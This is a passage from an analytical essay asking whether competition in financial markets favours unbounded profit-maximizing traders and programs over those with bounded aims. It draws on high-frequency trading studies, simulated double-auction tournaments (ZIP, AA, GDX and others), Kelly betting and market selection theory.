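Recent figures are harder to find. A 2026 newsletter, *Quant Enthusiasts*, puts Citadel Securities at about 25 percent of US share trading, Hudson River Trading at 20 percent and Jane Street at 10 percent, but gives no source. If these figures are roughly right, the business is still concentrated, though they also include trades with retail customers, which involve no race. Being close to the exchange still seems valuable. According to headlines on Risk.net's page *High-frequency trading (HFT)*, a ban on colocation in China forced brokers to move high-frequency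 traders' servers, and firms rushed for space in nearby data centers.

Exchanges have a reason to keep selling speed. Budish argued, in a talk summarized by a16z crypto, that exchanges now make their money from data and speed rather than from trading fees. Each faster service gives firms that have the old one a reason to pay again.

### Inventory and aggressive orders

None of these studies measures how hard a firm optimizes or what its programs are built to achieve. The Swedish regressions include two variables that might look like signs of a firm's ambition, the size of the position it builds up during the day and the share of its trading it does with aggressive orders.

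An increase of one standard deviation in a firm's largest position of the day, relative to its trading volume, was associated with SEK 21,008 less revenue a day. A firm that wants as much profit as possible has good reason to keep its positions small, because a price move against a large position can wipe out thousands of small gains. So the result is not clear evidence that the market rewards restraint. Part of the link may also be arithmetic, because the measure divides the position by trading volume, and firms that trade more also earn more.

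Speed affects inventory too. In *Trading Fast and Slow*, Brogaard, Hagströmer and colleagues (2013) found that traders who bought the faster connection in the 2012 Stockholm upgrade then took on larger inventories and brought them back toward zero less often. Holding more shares was probably safer because they could revise their quotes sooner. A larger position can therefore reflect a faster connection as well as a greater willingness to take risk.

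An increase of one standard deviation in the share of aggressive orders was associated with SEK 5,481 more revenue a day, but the standard error was 3,865, so this could easily be chance. *Risk and Return in High Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and Kirilenko, 2014), an earlier study of S&P 500 futures, linked better performance to taking liquidity as well as to speed. Neither result is about the programs' aims.

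### Position limits and the Knight Capital loss

High-frequency traders' positions do have limits. Baron and colleagues noticed that the firms' total positions generally had sharp maximum and minimum values, as they would if the programs worked under fixed limits. In its simplest form, such a program solves

$$\max\ \mathrm{E}[\text{profit}] \quad\text{subject to}\quad -Q \le q \le Q$$

where *q* is the number of shares it holds, negative if it has sold shares it borrowed, and *Q* is the limit. With a limit of 5,000 shares, the program stops buying when it holds 5,000, but it goes on offering shares for sale and starts buying again as soon as it has sold some. A program with a bounded aim, such as a profit of $10,000 a day, would stop doing both. Futures exchanges and regulators also limit the size of positions, mainly to prevent any trader from dominating a market.

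Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2010, US brokers with direct access to an exchange must also check orders automatically before sending them on and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits. Previously, some brokers let fast clients send orders without such checks, partly because each check takes time. Competition for speed thus discouraged these checks until the rule made them mandatory. On the London exchange, the gateways run risk checks on the messages that firms send, so a firm cannot gain time by skipping them.

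Knight Capital, one of the largest US market makers, lost over $460 million in 2012 when its controls failed. On August 1, Knight began using new order-routing software, which its staff had installed on only seven of its eight servers. On the eighth, the new orders set off an old function that Knight had not used for years. The function was supposed to split a customer's order into small pieces and stop when the pieces added up to the whole, but Knight had since moved the code that kept count, so the function kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes, it turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it. Investors rescued the company, which merged with GETCO the following year to form KCG.

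The function that caused Knight's loss was meant to fill an order and stop, but the part that told it when to stop was missing. People sometimes cite the loss as an example of trading programs that pushed too hard, but the function wasn't seeking profit, so the loss isn't evidence about whether hard optimizers beat moderate ones. The loss does suggest that trading firms need working limits on all their programs.

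### Is speed a product of ambition?

Someone who believes competition favors systems that never stop optimizing can accept all the findings about speed and still object that firms become fast because they want to earn more. They rent space beside the exchange, pay for microwave links and hire engineers, which a firm content with its income would not do. On this view, competition that rewards speed rewards the ambition that led the firm to buy it. A regression that holds speed fixed then hides the effect of ambition, just as holding forecast quality fixed would hide the benefit of searching harder.

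Some of the evidence fits this, showing that some firms kept buying speed while others did not. Baron and colleagues, citing a later version of the study of the 2012 upgrade, report that only about half of the affected exchange members took the faster connection at once. Between 2010 and 2014, the five fastest firms cut their latency greatly, while the average across all firms hardly moved from about 25 milliseconds.

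The objection is strongest where rank matters, because a firm cannot safely stop at any level of speed. In 2010, the fastest firm in the sample reacted in 62 microseconds. If it had stayed at that speed, it would probably have dropped out of the top five by 2014. Going by the estimates above, its revenue would have fallen from about SEK 51,000 a day to about SEK 11,000.

A firm trying to maximize profit may turn down a faster connection, because if the fastest places are already taken, the upgrade may cost more than it brings in. Brogaard and colleagues found that the colocated traders who did not buy the fastest service in 2012 increased their share of active trading more than those who did. They suggest that traders specialized, with the fastest reacting to changes in the order book and the others to larger but slower news about companies and the economy. Their 2013 draft identifies the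 buyers from a list of subscriptions dated eleven weeks after the launch, so it can't show who decided quickly and who waited. On this evidence, the firms that didn't upgrade may have wanted profit just as much as those that did.

A firm with a bounded aim may also have to keep buying speed. Suppose its owners want SEK 25,000 a day and have no use for more. According to the Swedish estimates, only firms in the top five earn that much, so the firm has to stay in that group. It would have to buy each new connection when its rivals do, just as a firm seeking as much profit as possible would. The two firms would differ only in what they did with opportunities beyond SEK 25,000, and nobody has studied that.

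Speed also brings in money when ambition stays the same. Rain weakens microwave signals, so in bad weather the firms with the best links between Chicago and New York lose part of their lead, though they want profit just as much. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found that at such times other traders lost less to better-informed ones and trading became cheaper. This is better evidence than the Stockholm upgrades that speed itself brings in money, because firms don't control the weather. It does not show why the firms built the links, and ambition may well be part of the reason.

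Even if ambition is what separates winners from losers, it belongs to the firm, and the firm's programs may have different aims. The owners may want to earn more without limit, while the program they run beside the exchange only follows a rule, such as buying a certain stock whenever the index future rises by a given amount. That program has no goal of ever-greater profit. Trading firms also run many programs that stop when a task is done, such as buying 10,000 shares for a customer. An owner with unlimited ambitions can start another when one finishes.

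An ambitious owner puts pressure on programs by replacing any that earns less than an available alternative. Competition between firms would therefore work against programs with bounded aims if stopping early lost the firm money it could not make another way. That loss may be small if the firm can run a thousand programs that each stop at a target, or restart one every morning.

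## When trading algorithms are equally fast, does the one that tries harder win?

Researchers can only roughly separate a firm's speed from its strategy using records from real exchanges. In simulated markets, they control each program's speed, and since about 1990 they have usually made the programs equally fast. The programs also receive similar orders to fill, so differences in profit come from their pricing rules or from luck.

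Most of these simulations copy a classroom experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Each buyer has an order to buy a unit and a limit price, the most it may pay. Each seller has a unit to sell and a minimum price it may accept. A buyer with a limit of $1.60 who pays $1.53 makes a profit of seven cents. Traders may post or accept quotes at any time, as on an exchange. Economists compare the resulting prices with the equilibrium price, at which buyers want as many units as sellers offer.

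### Random bidders and a patient one

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders with programs that bid at random, except that they could not buy above or sell below their limit prices. Together these programs, now known as ZIC traders (for "zero intelligence, constrained"), earned close to 100 percent of the profit possible in the market.

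Random bidding can make a market efficient because the price affects only how a buyer and a seller split their gain. If the buyer's limit is $1.60 and the seller's is $1.50, the two gain ten cents between them at any price in that range. A market can therefore be efficient even if its traders bargain badly. *Adaptive-Aggressive Traders Don't Dominate* (Snashall and Cliff, 2019) reports that ZIC traders' individual profits were much further than human traders' profits from what they would have earned at the equilibrium price. Dave Cliff showed in 1997 that prices among ZIC traders settle near the equilibrium only for certain patterns of supply and demand.

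A simple trading program beat more sophisticated ones in tournaments run by the Santa Fe Institute, a research center in New Mexico. *Characterizing effective trading strategies* (Rust, Miller and Palmer, 1994) compares the 30 programs entered in 1990 and 1991. Some predicted prices statistically, some solved explicit optimization problems and some learned from experience. A rule of thumb by Todd Kaplan, an economist at the University of Minnesota, beat all the others. His program let them negotiate until the bid and the ask were close together or time was running out, then accepted the best price on offer. Miller, Palmer and Rust describe the market as synchronized, so calculating faster gave no program an advantage.

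The program is known as Kaplan's sniper, but it did not race to trade at stale prices. It did little searching and, like a satisficer, accepted a deal once the spread was narrow enough. But it had no total profit at which it would stop trading, so its success is not evidence about bounded aims. Simplicity alone doesn't explain the win. Chen and Tai point out in *A Comparison of Effective Trading Agents in Double Auction Markets* that other entries shared the sniper's main traits, such as making no predictions and not adapting, and some of them did badly.

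The sniper also depended on other traders to negotiate, because if everyone waits, nobody posts the prices that a sniper needs. Hanifan, Watson and colleagues (2021), in *Time Matters*, report that a market becomes less efficient when too many of its traders use the sniper's rule. A strategy that wins a tournament and spreads can thus undermine the conditions that made it profitable.

Chen and Tai later ran their own contests, in a market that moved in discrete steps so that calculating speed could not affect the results. Each market had four buyers and four sellers, with strategies assigned at random. In 1,000 match-ups of 1,000 simulated days each, a program called GD earned the most on average. GD estimates how likely traders are to accept each possible price. Programs that adapted to the market generally earned more than those that followed fixed rules, though their profits also varied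 more.

They then added a trader that kept a population of rules, tried them in the market, and recombined and mutated the better ones. Over 7,000 days, the versions with 5 and 50 rules overtook every other strategy, including GD, while the version with 20 came close to GD but did not pass it on average. These contests are good evidence that searching harder helps when every trader has time to search. The rules did not need to be complicated, since those in the population of five had shrunk to almost the simplest possible form by the end. Learning took hundreds of days or more. A larger population needed fewer rounds of breeding, but each round took 100 days with 50 rules, compared with 10 days with 5.

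### How the Adaptive-Aggressive trader bids

For over a decade, many researchers thought that the best published program was the Adaptive-Aggressive trader, or AA, which Perukrishnen Vytelingum introduced in his 2006 doctoral thesis. Its usual rivals range from programs that hardly calculate to one that calculates a great deal. For a buyer, they work as follows:

- ZIC bids a random price up to its limit.
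- SHVR, or "shaver", bids one tick (the smallest price step) above the best bid, unless that would exceed its limit.
- GVWY, or "giveaway", always bids its limit price.
- ZIP, or "zero intelligence plus", aims for a profit margin and adjusts it after quotes and trades. If another buyer outbids it, it lowers its margin and bids more.
- GDX extends GD. It estimates the chance that each price will succeed from past quotes and trades, then uses dynamic programming, a way of planning a series of decisions, to choose the price with the highest expected long-run profit.

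AA, like ZIP, bids

$$Q = L(1-\mu)$$

where *L* is its limit price and *μ* its profit margin. To set the margin, it first estimates the equilibrium price from a moving average of recent trades. It then compares its limit with the estimate. A buyer whose limit is above the estimate should be able to trade at a profit, so AA becomes more passive, raising its margin. A buyer whose limit is below the estimate will struggle to find a seller, so AA becomes more aggressive and cuts its margin. It also adjusts after each quote or trade, much as ZIP does, and tracks how far prices stray from the estimated equilibrium in order to adapt to a volatile market.

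Suppose AA estimates the equilibrium at $1.54. A buyer with a limit of $1.60 might keep a 5 percent margin and bid $1.52, while another with a limit of $1.50 might drop its margin to zero and bid $1.50. The second is more aggressive, although it bids less and has less to gain. AA's aggressiveness parameter sets how much profit a trader gives up on a unit for a better chance of trading it, not a level of profit at which the trader would stop. All six programs either try to make as much profit as they can from their orders or follow a fixed rule that their designers wrote with profit in mind.

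### An order that depended on the company

Researchers tested each new program against earlier ones and usually reported that the new one won. By 2011 they generally accepted that AA beat GDX, GDX beat ZIP and ZIP beat ZIC. Vytelingum's evidence for AA was that it beat GDX and ZIP by small margins in about 25,000 simulated sessions.

In a 2015 master's thesis, Daniel Vach varied the proportions of AA, GDX and ZIP traders. Of the 25 mixtures that contained more than one kind, GDX did best in 14, AA in 10 and ZIP in one. With one ZIP trader for every five AA traders, the ZIP trader earned 99.5 percent of the profit expected of it and the AA traders 88.5 percent. Cliff (2019) ran more than 3.4 million sessions that mixed AA, ZIP, ZIC and SHVR. AA remained competitive in markets like Smith's, but ZIP and SHVR earned more than AA when new orders arrived continuously and the equilibrium price moved,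 as in real markets.

Cliff concluded that AA had succeeded largely because its design suited Smith's kind of experiment. But Snashall and Cliff, who ran over a million sessions based on Vytelingum's own tests, found that GDX could beat AA even there. The two performed similarly when the equilibrium price stayed fixed. When it jumped or drifted, GDX earned on average 93.8 percent of the expected profit and AA earned 90.0 percent. GDX's lead was similar when ZIC replaced ZIP among the other traders. The difference between AA and GDX was statistically significant in 16 of these 18 tests.

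A program can therefore win against one set of rivals and lose against another while its own search stays the same. The selection gradient on how hard a program searches (see the earlier section on correlated traits) would depend on which other programs are present. In *Parameterised-Response Zero-Intelligence Traders*, Cliff (2021) let programs adjust to one another. Each trader had a setting that skewed its random bids toward or away from its limit price, and it repeatedly tried nearby settings and adopted whichever earned most. The population went through long stable periods with occasional changes, because the best setting for one trader depended on what the others were doing.

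### When thinking takes time

In all these contests, the simulator artificially stopped the market while each program calculated, so slower programs were at no disadvantage. Snashall and Cliff timed their versions and found that GDX took about 78 microseconds to respond, AA about 6 and ZIP about 5.

Rollins and Cliff (2020), in *Which Trading Agent is Best?*, rebuilt the simulator so that the traders ran in parallel. Each had an equal share of the processor's time, and the exchange handled orders in the sequence they arrived. A faster program could take a trade while a slower one was still working out its price. For each pair of programs, they ran 500 sessions at each of 19 ratios of traders, from 1:19 to 19:1. The program with the higher average profit per trader won the session.

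When the traders took turns, the results matched the accepted order. When they ran in parallel, the order became ZIP, AA, ZIC, GDX. AA still beat ZIC, by 7,370 sessions to 2,130, but lost to ZIP by 4,383 to 5,117. GDX, which does the most computation, lost to ZIP by 2,574 to 6,926 and to ZIC, which needs one line of code to choose a price, by 4,300 to 5,199.

*Methods Matter* (Cliff and Rollins, 2020) extended the comparison to all six programs and 1.14 million sessions, half of them with a moving equilibrium price. The table gives the first program's share of wins in some of the contests, each of about 19,000 sessions.

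| Contest, with a moving price | Traders take turns | Traders run in parallel |
|---|---|---|
| AA against ZIP | 80% | 49% |
| AA against GDX | 81% | 46% |
| GDX against ZIP | 68% | 26% |
| GDX against GVWY | 42% | 29% |
| GDX against SHVR | 20% | 86% |
| ZIP against ZIC | 46% | 90% |

With a fixed price, AA beat all five rivals even when the programs ran in parallel, though it won only 50.5 percent of sessions against GDX. With a moving price, no program beat all the others. ZIP beat four rivals, AA and GVWY three each, GDX and SHVR two each, and ZIC one.

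GVWY does well because of how an exchange sets prices. If a seller is waiting at $1.53, a GVWY buyer with a limit of $1.60 bids $1.60 but pays $1.53, and keeps seven cents. It profits only when another trader has already posted a better price than its limit, so it makes nothing on a bid that waits in the book until a seller accepts it. But it never misses a trade by holding out for a better price.

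Computing time cannot explain the whole change. SHVR calculates far less than GDX, yet when the two ran in parallel, GDX went from losing 80 percent of their contests to winning 86 percent. ZIC calculates less than ZIP and also did much worse in parallel. The new simulator evidently changed more than the penalty for slow calculation, perhaps including how often each program could revise a quote. GDX is also slow partly because Snashall and Cliff wrote their version to be easy to read. They suggest that storing some calculations in advance might narrow the gap. A trading firm would have a strong reason to do that, so a program that optimizes harder would not necessarily lose to simpler ones.

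The results also conflict over AA and GDX. When traders took turns and the price moved, Snashall and Cliff found GDX ahead, whereas Cliff and Rollins found that AA won 81 percent of the contests. The first study mixed four kinds of trader and averaged the share of expected profit each earned, while the second mixed two kinds and counted sessions won. A program that often wins by a little and occasionally loses heavily would look better on the second measure.

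### How much speed a better strategy is worth

Hanifan and colleagues found that AA beat all four rival strategies they tested when speeds were equal. In their simulations, a trader that was twice as fast got twice as many turns. Ten buyers and ten sellers traded for 330 time steps, receiving new orders every 30 steps. Half used AA and half used one rival strategy. The researchers slowed AA down by factors of up to 40 and ran each setting 100 times. They also measured how long each program takes to compute, over more than 52 million function calls.

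| Rival | AA falls behind when it is slower by a factor of | Measured factor |
|---|---|---|
| GVWY | 10 to 20 | 2.3 |
| ZIP | 10 to 20 | 1.1 |
| ZIC | 5 to 10 | 1.3 |
| SHVR | 1 to 2 | 1.4 |

Against three of the rivals, AA's better pricing could offset at least a fivefold disadvantage in speed, far more than the slowdown from its extra calculation. Against SHVR, it could offset less than a twofold disadvantage. When each program ran at its measured speed, SHVR earned significantly more than AA, and most of the other pairings showed no significant difference. SHVR computes quickly and still follows the market because it reacts to the current best price and keeps no record of the past. But Cliff and Rollins found that AA beat SHVR in 56 percent of sessions in parallel trading with a fixed price, so SHVR's advantage may depend on how the simulator represents speed.

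Speed gaps in real markets can be much larger. Among the Swedish high-frequency traders, the firm at the 90th percentile of latency took about 12,000 times as long to react as the firm at the 10th. If AA's tolerance for delay is any guide, a better pricing rule could not make up for a gap like that when firms compete for the same trade. It could determine which firm does better when they are similarly fast or are not racing each other.

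### Settling before the deadline

Hanifan and colleagues also tested a change that has nothing to do with computing speed. ZIP can hold out for a margin that nobody will give it. In one market made up of ZIP traders, none of the five buyers who should have been able to trade did so in the last 30 seconds, and one of them was still insisting on a margin of almost 25 percent. The researchers gave ZIP a sense of urgency by adapting a rule that the economist Steven Gjerstad had written for another program. The new version, ZIPP, waits a random time before it must quote again, and the average wait is

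$$\lambda = \frac{\beta\,(T - \alpha t)}{S\,T}$$

Here *T* is the length of the trading period, *t* the time elapsed, *S* the trader's profit, and *α* and *β* are constants. With *α* set to 0.95, the average wait for a given profit is a twentieth as long at the close as at the start. Each urgent quote moves toward the limit price by the remaining gap divided by the remaining time, or by one tick if that is more. A buyer with a limit of 100 who is bidding 87 adds one tick with 30 seconds left and 2.6 with five seconds left.

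ZIPP was tested under five patterns of supply and demand, with 25 sessions in each condition. It earned significantly more than ZIP, both when all the traders in a market used the same algorithm and when the two competed. ZIPP also beat GDX. AA beat ZIPP in a direct contest, but the two did about equally well in markets that contained AA, GDX and ZIPP.

ZIPP earned more by accepting less on individual trades. Its designers wanted more total profit, so this was good optimization rather than a failure to maximize profit. Still, a program that holds out for the best price on each unit can lose to one that accepts a worse price, because an unfilled order earns nothing.

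### Capital, exit and enough

Wealth plays no role in any of these simulations. A trader typically handles one unit at a time, never needs a loan and can't go bankrupt. Earning a lot one day doesn't lead it to trade in larger size the next. The researchers set the number of traders of each kind, so unsuccessful programs don't leave and new ones don't enter. In most of the studies, messages reach the exchange instantly.

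Above all, none of the programs in these contests turns down a profitable trade because it has already made enough. An order to buy one unit ends when the program buys it, but the program then takes the next order. The contests compare ways of pursuing profit, so they don't test whether a program that seeks unlimited profit beats one that seeks a fixed amount.

The scoring would also make it hard to test the claim about bounded aims. Suppose an AA trader stopped for the session after earning $10, while an otherwise identical one continued and earned $15. By the usual measure, the second would win every time, but the first would start the next session with the same orders and the same chances, and its owner might have received what he wanted. To test whether competition eliminates such a trader, a simulation would have to make traders fund their survival or growth from profits, and include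 some cost that rises when rivals do better.

### What firms compete on when an exchange blunts speed

Exchanges can reduce the value of speed by changing their rules. Budish, Cramton and Shim propose the most thorough change, which is to hold auctions at regular intervals. In the earlier example of shares on offer at $1.53 and newly worth $1.56, the first message took the whole gain. If the exchange holds an auction every tenth of a second, the competing messages usually arrive in time for the same auction, so the firm offering the shares can cancel. Even if it doesn't, its rivals bid against one another until the price reaches $1.56. The firm sells at a fair price, and nobody profits from being first.

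Speed still matters when news arrives just before an auction closes. But if one firm is 100 microseconds faster than another, only about one piece of news in a thousand arrives when the faster firm can respond and the slower one can't. The theory therefore predicts that firms will compete mainly on price, by trading cheaply and by estimating better than others what a share is worth. Searching hard for a good forecast and having data that others lack would both become more valuable relative to being first. Every firm in the model has the same open-ended aim, so the model makes no prediction about a firm that would stop once it reached a target.

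The effects of a speed bump, which delays messages before they reach the order book, depend on which messages it delays. The US exchange IEX delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds. If a cancellation and the orders racing against it are all delayed equally, the same message still arrives first. IEX protects some resting orders by adjusting their prices itself, without the delay. An exchange can also delay only the orders that would trade immediately. A quoting firm can then withdraw a stale price without being the fastest, if it reacts within the delay. But it can also use the delay to withdraw prices before ordinary investors can trade at them, for example when it sees a large buyer start trading on another exchange.

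Aquilina and colleagues estimate from their London data that eliminating these races would reduce investors' cost of trading by 17 percent. They did not observe a market without races, but the estimate fits the finding that trading became cheaper when rain slowed the microwave links between Chicago and New York.

A researcher could find out who benefits when speed matters less by comparing individual firms' revenue on wet and dry days and checking whether the gains go to the firms that forecast best. A fall in average trading costs can't show this, because it would look the same whether the fast firms' lost profit went to better forecasters, slower firms with ordinary forecasts, or investors.

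## Does the growth of wealth in markets favor traders who want more?

Unlike the programs in the simulated markets, real traders can reinvest what they earn, so a small difference in earnings may compound until one trader owns most of the market. Economists have argued since 1950 about which traders this process favors.

### Profit and survival

Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, started from the fact that firms cannot foresee the results of their decisions. One choice may offer a higher average profit and another a narrower range of outcomes, so a firm can't choose between them just by aiming to maximize profit. He concluded that firms survive according to the profits they actually make, whatever their aims.

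Alchian imagined thousands of travelers leaving Chicago on roads they chose at random, only one of which has gasoline stations. Soon only the travelers on that road are still moving, and an observer might credit them with foresight. If someone then moves the gasoline to another road, a different group starts moving again, although nobody has changed course.

A long record of success needn't mean skill either. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair plays until the winner of the first toss is no longer ahead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A trading firm may also have stayed ahead for a decade by luck, and judging whether it did requires knowing how many firms started.

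By Alchian's standard, a firm that settles for enough profit can survive, but Friedman expected firms that behave like maximizers to outgrow it. Sidney Winter, later with Richard Nelson, built a model in which profit maximizers' retained earnings grow fastest, so these firms come to dominate. The model holds prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. Blume and Easley showed in 2002 that if prices can change, inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones, because each firm's profitability depends on how much capital its rivals have.

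### How much to stake

The simplest model of compounding has one bettor and no rivals. Suppose the bettor wins 55 percent of a long series of even-odds bets and stakes the same fraction *f* of current wealth each time. The average growth of the logarithm of wealth per bet is

$$g(f) = 0.55\,\ln(1+f) + 0.45\,\ln(1-f)$$

The table shows what happens to $100 over 1,000 bets.

| Stake | Log growth per bet | Wealth after 550 wins and 450 losses | Average wealth over all possible sequences |
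|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.38% | $4,300 | $14,700 |
| 10% | 0.50% | $15,000 | $2.1 million |
| 20% | −0.01% | $87 | $40 billion |

With a 20 percent stake, one win and one loss turn $100 into $96, and over many bets these shortfalls use up the bettor's advantage. The average in the last column is enormous only because a few extremely lucky sequences pull it up. A bettor who stakes everything is ruined by the first loss. Tijms (2024) therefore advises investors to put a fixed fraction of their bankroll into each transaction and keep the rest in reserve, instead of investing all of it every time.

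Under the Kelly rule, the best fraction to bet at even odds is the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, here 10 percent. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, showed that a gambler who receives tips over an unreliable line cannot make his money grow faster than the line transmits information. In the example, the limit is 0.50 percent a bet. It would be 2.0 percent if the tips were good enough to win 60 percent of bets. Better information raises the limit, but staking more than the best fraction makes the money grow more slowly.

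The example shows that a trader can lose by betting more, but not that wanting less is an advantage, because the Kelly bettor still maximizes the logarithm of wealth and always prefers more wealth to less.

A bettor with a bounded aim might instead follow the Kelly rule until it had $10,000 and then stop, which would typically take about 920 bets. After another 1,000 bets, an identical bettor that kept going would have about $1.5 million. The one that stopped would still have $10,000, less than 1 percent of their combined money.

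### Betting against other traders

Kelly's gambler faces fixed odds, but in a market the odds are prices, which depend on other traders' beliefs and wealth. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, work through a market with two assets, each of which pays out in one of two possible events. For example, the events could be rain and dry weather, with a true chance of rain of 55 percent.

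Two traders each invest $100 in two assets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it stays dry. One trader correctly puts the chance of rain at 55 percent, and the other puts it at 65 percent. If both want to maximize the expected logarithm of their wealth, each divides its money between the assets in proportion to its beliefs. The rain asset then costs 60 cents, the average of their beliefs weighted by their money, and the dry asset costs 40 cents. If it rains, the accurate trader ends up with $91.67 and the other with $108.33. If it stays dry, the accurate trader ends up with $112.50 and the other with $87.50. The accurate trader gains about $1 on average.

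Over 100 periods, 55 of them rainy, the inaccurate trader's wealth falls to about 12 cents for every dollar the accurate one has. As money moves to the accurate trader, the price of the rain asset moves toward 55 cents, so the market's forecast becomes more accurate. Blume and Easley point out that the arithmetic is the same as in Bayes' rule for updating beliefs.

In 2000, Alvaro Sandroni proved a more general version of this result, which economists call the market selection hypothesis, for an economy where wealth consists of dividend-paying assets. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) extended it to any economy that meets two main conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning traders can bet on every possible event, and the total amount available to consume each period must stay within fixed bounds.

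In such an economy, each trader has a survival index. When the chances of events stay constant over time, it is

$$s_i = \log\beta_i - \sum_s \rho_s \log\frac{\rho_s}{\rho^i_s}$$

Here *β* is trader *i*'s discount factor, the weight it puts on consumption one period later relative to consumption now. A patient trader has a *β* close to 1. *ρ* is the true probability of event *s*, and *ρ* with a superscript *i* is the trader's estimate. The sum, called relative entropy, measures how far the trader's beliefs are from the truth and is zero when they are correct. A trader vanishes, meaning its consumption falls toward zero, if any other trader has a higher index.

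In the rain example, the inaccurate trader's relative entropy is 0.021, an error that greater patience can offset. With a discount factor of 0.99, the inaccurate trader would drive out an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.96, and prices would stay wrong permanently. It would not drive out an accurate trader with a discount factor of 0.97.

The index does not include attitudes to risk. As a trader falls behind, the value it places on one more unit of consumption grows without limit relative to the value its rival places on one. Since total consumption is bounded, this can happen only if the losing trader's consumption approaches zero, whatever its attitude to risk. Risk attitudes do affect how fast its consumption declines. Massari (2017) notes in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* that less risk-averse traders trade more aggressively, so consumption shifts between them faster.

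The theorem assumes that every trader always prefers more consumption to less, so it does not compare such traders with traders who want no more. It shows that, among traders who always want more, those who take the most risk have no advantage.

### How much optimization survival takes

A trader can also do well in these models without much calculation. Blume and Easley describe work by Rabah Amir, Igor Evstigneev and others on simple rules that ignore current prices. A trader who divides its money among assets in proportion to the payoffs it expects from them drives out all the others, as long as it forecasts correctly and no rival uses an equivalent rule. Following this rule takes almost no search, but forecasting correctly might take a great deal.

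Trying to learn too much at once can be a handicap. Suppose that two traders both learn by Bayes' rule and both allow for the truth, but one has an extra number to estimate. Both converge on the right answer, but the one with more to estimate learns more slowly, and its share of wealth shrinks toward zero. In a market of log-utility traders, the ratio of its wealth to its rival's falls roughly as one over the square root of elapsed time. After 10,000 periods it would have about a hundredth as much as its rival, give or take a constant factor.

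Copying the most successful trader may not work either. Massari considers a market where two equally inaccurate traders keep overtaking each other and a third always adopts the beliefs of whichever is ahead. The copier switches only after the new leader has pulled ahead, so it misses part of every gain. These losses add up, and the copier's share of wealth shrinks toward zero even though it pays no trading costs.

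Information also costs money, and Emanuela Sciubba showed in 2005 that uninformed traders can survive alongside those who pay for it.

Traders can also survive by declining to bet. Scott Condie's 2008 model includes traders who are unsure of the odds and judge every portfolio by the worst odds they consider possible. If total consumption never varies, such a trader can avoid trading and survive beside an expert. If total consumption does vary, somebody has to bear the risk, and the expert earns a return for doing so. The cautious trader then does not survive if the true odds lie strictly inside the range it considers possible.

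### When markets are incomplete or the economy grows

An inaccurate trader may drive out an accurate one when they cannot bet on everything they disagree about. In an example by Blume and Easley, two traders start with equal wealth and can buy only one asset. It doubles their money each period, but the optimist expects it to triple and so saves more. By the eleventh date, the accurate trader has less than 2 percent of their combined wealth. If the accurate trader could buy something that pays only when the optimist is wrong, it would drive out the optimist instead. Real markets also limit what traders can bet on, so this exception may matter a good deal, though Blume and Easley call the example contrived.

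The result can also fail when the economy grows. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, studied two traders with the same preferences and different beliefs. They found that the better forecaster is sure to win if either total consumption or relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when a trader's consumption rises by 1 percent.

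A poor forecaster can survive if, for example, each extra unit of consumption lowers the value of the next one by 1 percent. Relative risk aversion then rises without limit as the traders get richer. If the forecasting error is as large as in the rain example, the gap between the two traders' consumption widens by only about two units a period. If total consumption starts at 1,000 units and grows by 1 percent a period, it exceeds 20 million after 1,000 periods, while the gap is only about 2,100. The two traders then consume almost equal shares, although one has forecast badly all along.

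In a growing economy, traders with equally good forecasts can end up with different shares of wealth if their preferences differ. When relative risk aversion is constant for each trader, Blume and Easley's formula amounts to subtracting *γG* from the survival index, where *γ* is the trader's relative risk aversion and *G* is the growth rate of total consumption. Suppose that the economy grows by 2 percent a period, and that in the rain example the accurate trader has a *γ* of 2 and the inaccurate one a *γ* of 0.5. Growth then lowers the accurate trader's index by 0.040 and the inaccurate trader's by 0.010. The difference of 0.030 is larger than the 0.021 penalty for inaccurate beliefs, so the inaccurate trader ends up with almost all the wealth.

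This comes closer than anything else in the theory to showing that markets favor traders who want more. The value of extra consumption falls quickly for a trader with a high *γ*, so a trader like this who expects to be richer later has less reason to save now. Blume and Easley note that the same thing would happen in an economy without risk, so the difference lies in willingness to wait. A trader can also vanish in this sense while consuming more every period. In the example, the accurate trader's consumption grows by about 1.6 percent a period, but its share of the total approaches zero because the economy grows by 2 percent.

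In a preliminary draft, *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!*, Massari (2014) found another exception in markets with an unlimited number of traders. He compared skilled traders who learn from experience with a crowd whose fixed beliefs cover every possibility. If relative risk aversion is below 1, the crowd saves more, because most of its members think prices are wrong and see a chance to profit. The crowd as a whole then drives out the skilled traders. If relative risk aversion is above 1, the skilled traders win.

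### What happens to a trader who stops reinvesting

The strongest argument that traders' aims matter rests on the discount factor, which measures their patience. A trader that decides it has enough and takes its profits out of the market acts like an impatient trader, and the theory predicts that impatient traders vanish.

Suppose that two traders have the same beliefs and logarithmic utility, but one has a discount factor of 0.98 and the other 0.99. The first spends 2 percent of its wealth each period and the second 1 percent. The first trader's consumption relative to its rival's shrinks by a factor of 0.98/0.99 each period, so after 100 periods it has fallen to

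$$\left(\frac{0.98}{0.99}\right)^{100} \approx 0.36$$

of its starting level, and after 500 periods to less than 1 percent. With a relative risk aversion of 2, the figure after 100 periods would be 60 percent. If two programs trade equally well, a small difference in how much their owners take out can thus eventually decide which one has nearly all the money. In 1992, Blume and Easley had already shown that a trader who has the highest savings rate and bets in line with the true probabilities ends up with all the wealth.

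However, an owner who has enough doesn't necessarily save less. Suppose that two owners each have $100 million invested at 5 percent. One is content with $1 million a year and leaves the rest invested. The other always wants more and takes out 2 percent of the fund each year. After 30 years, the contented owner has about $366 million and the other about $236 million. The contented owner ends up richer because growth depends on how much owners leave invested rather than on how much they want. A program that stops trading at a profit target is worse off than the contented owner because it doesn't earn the extra money.

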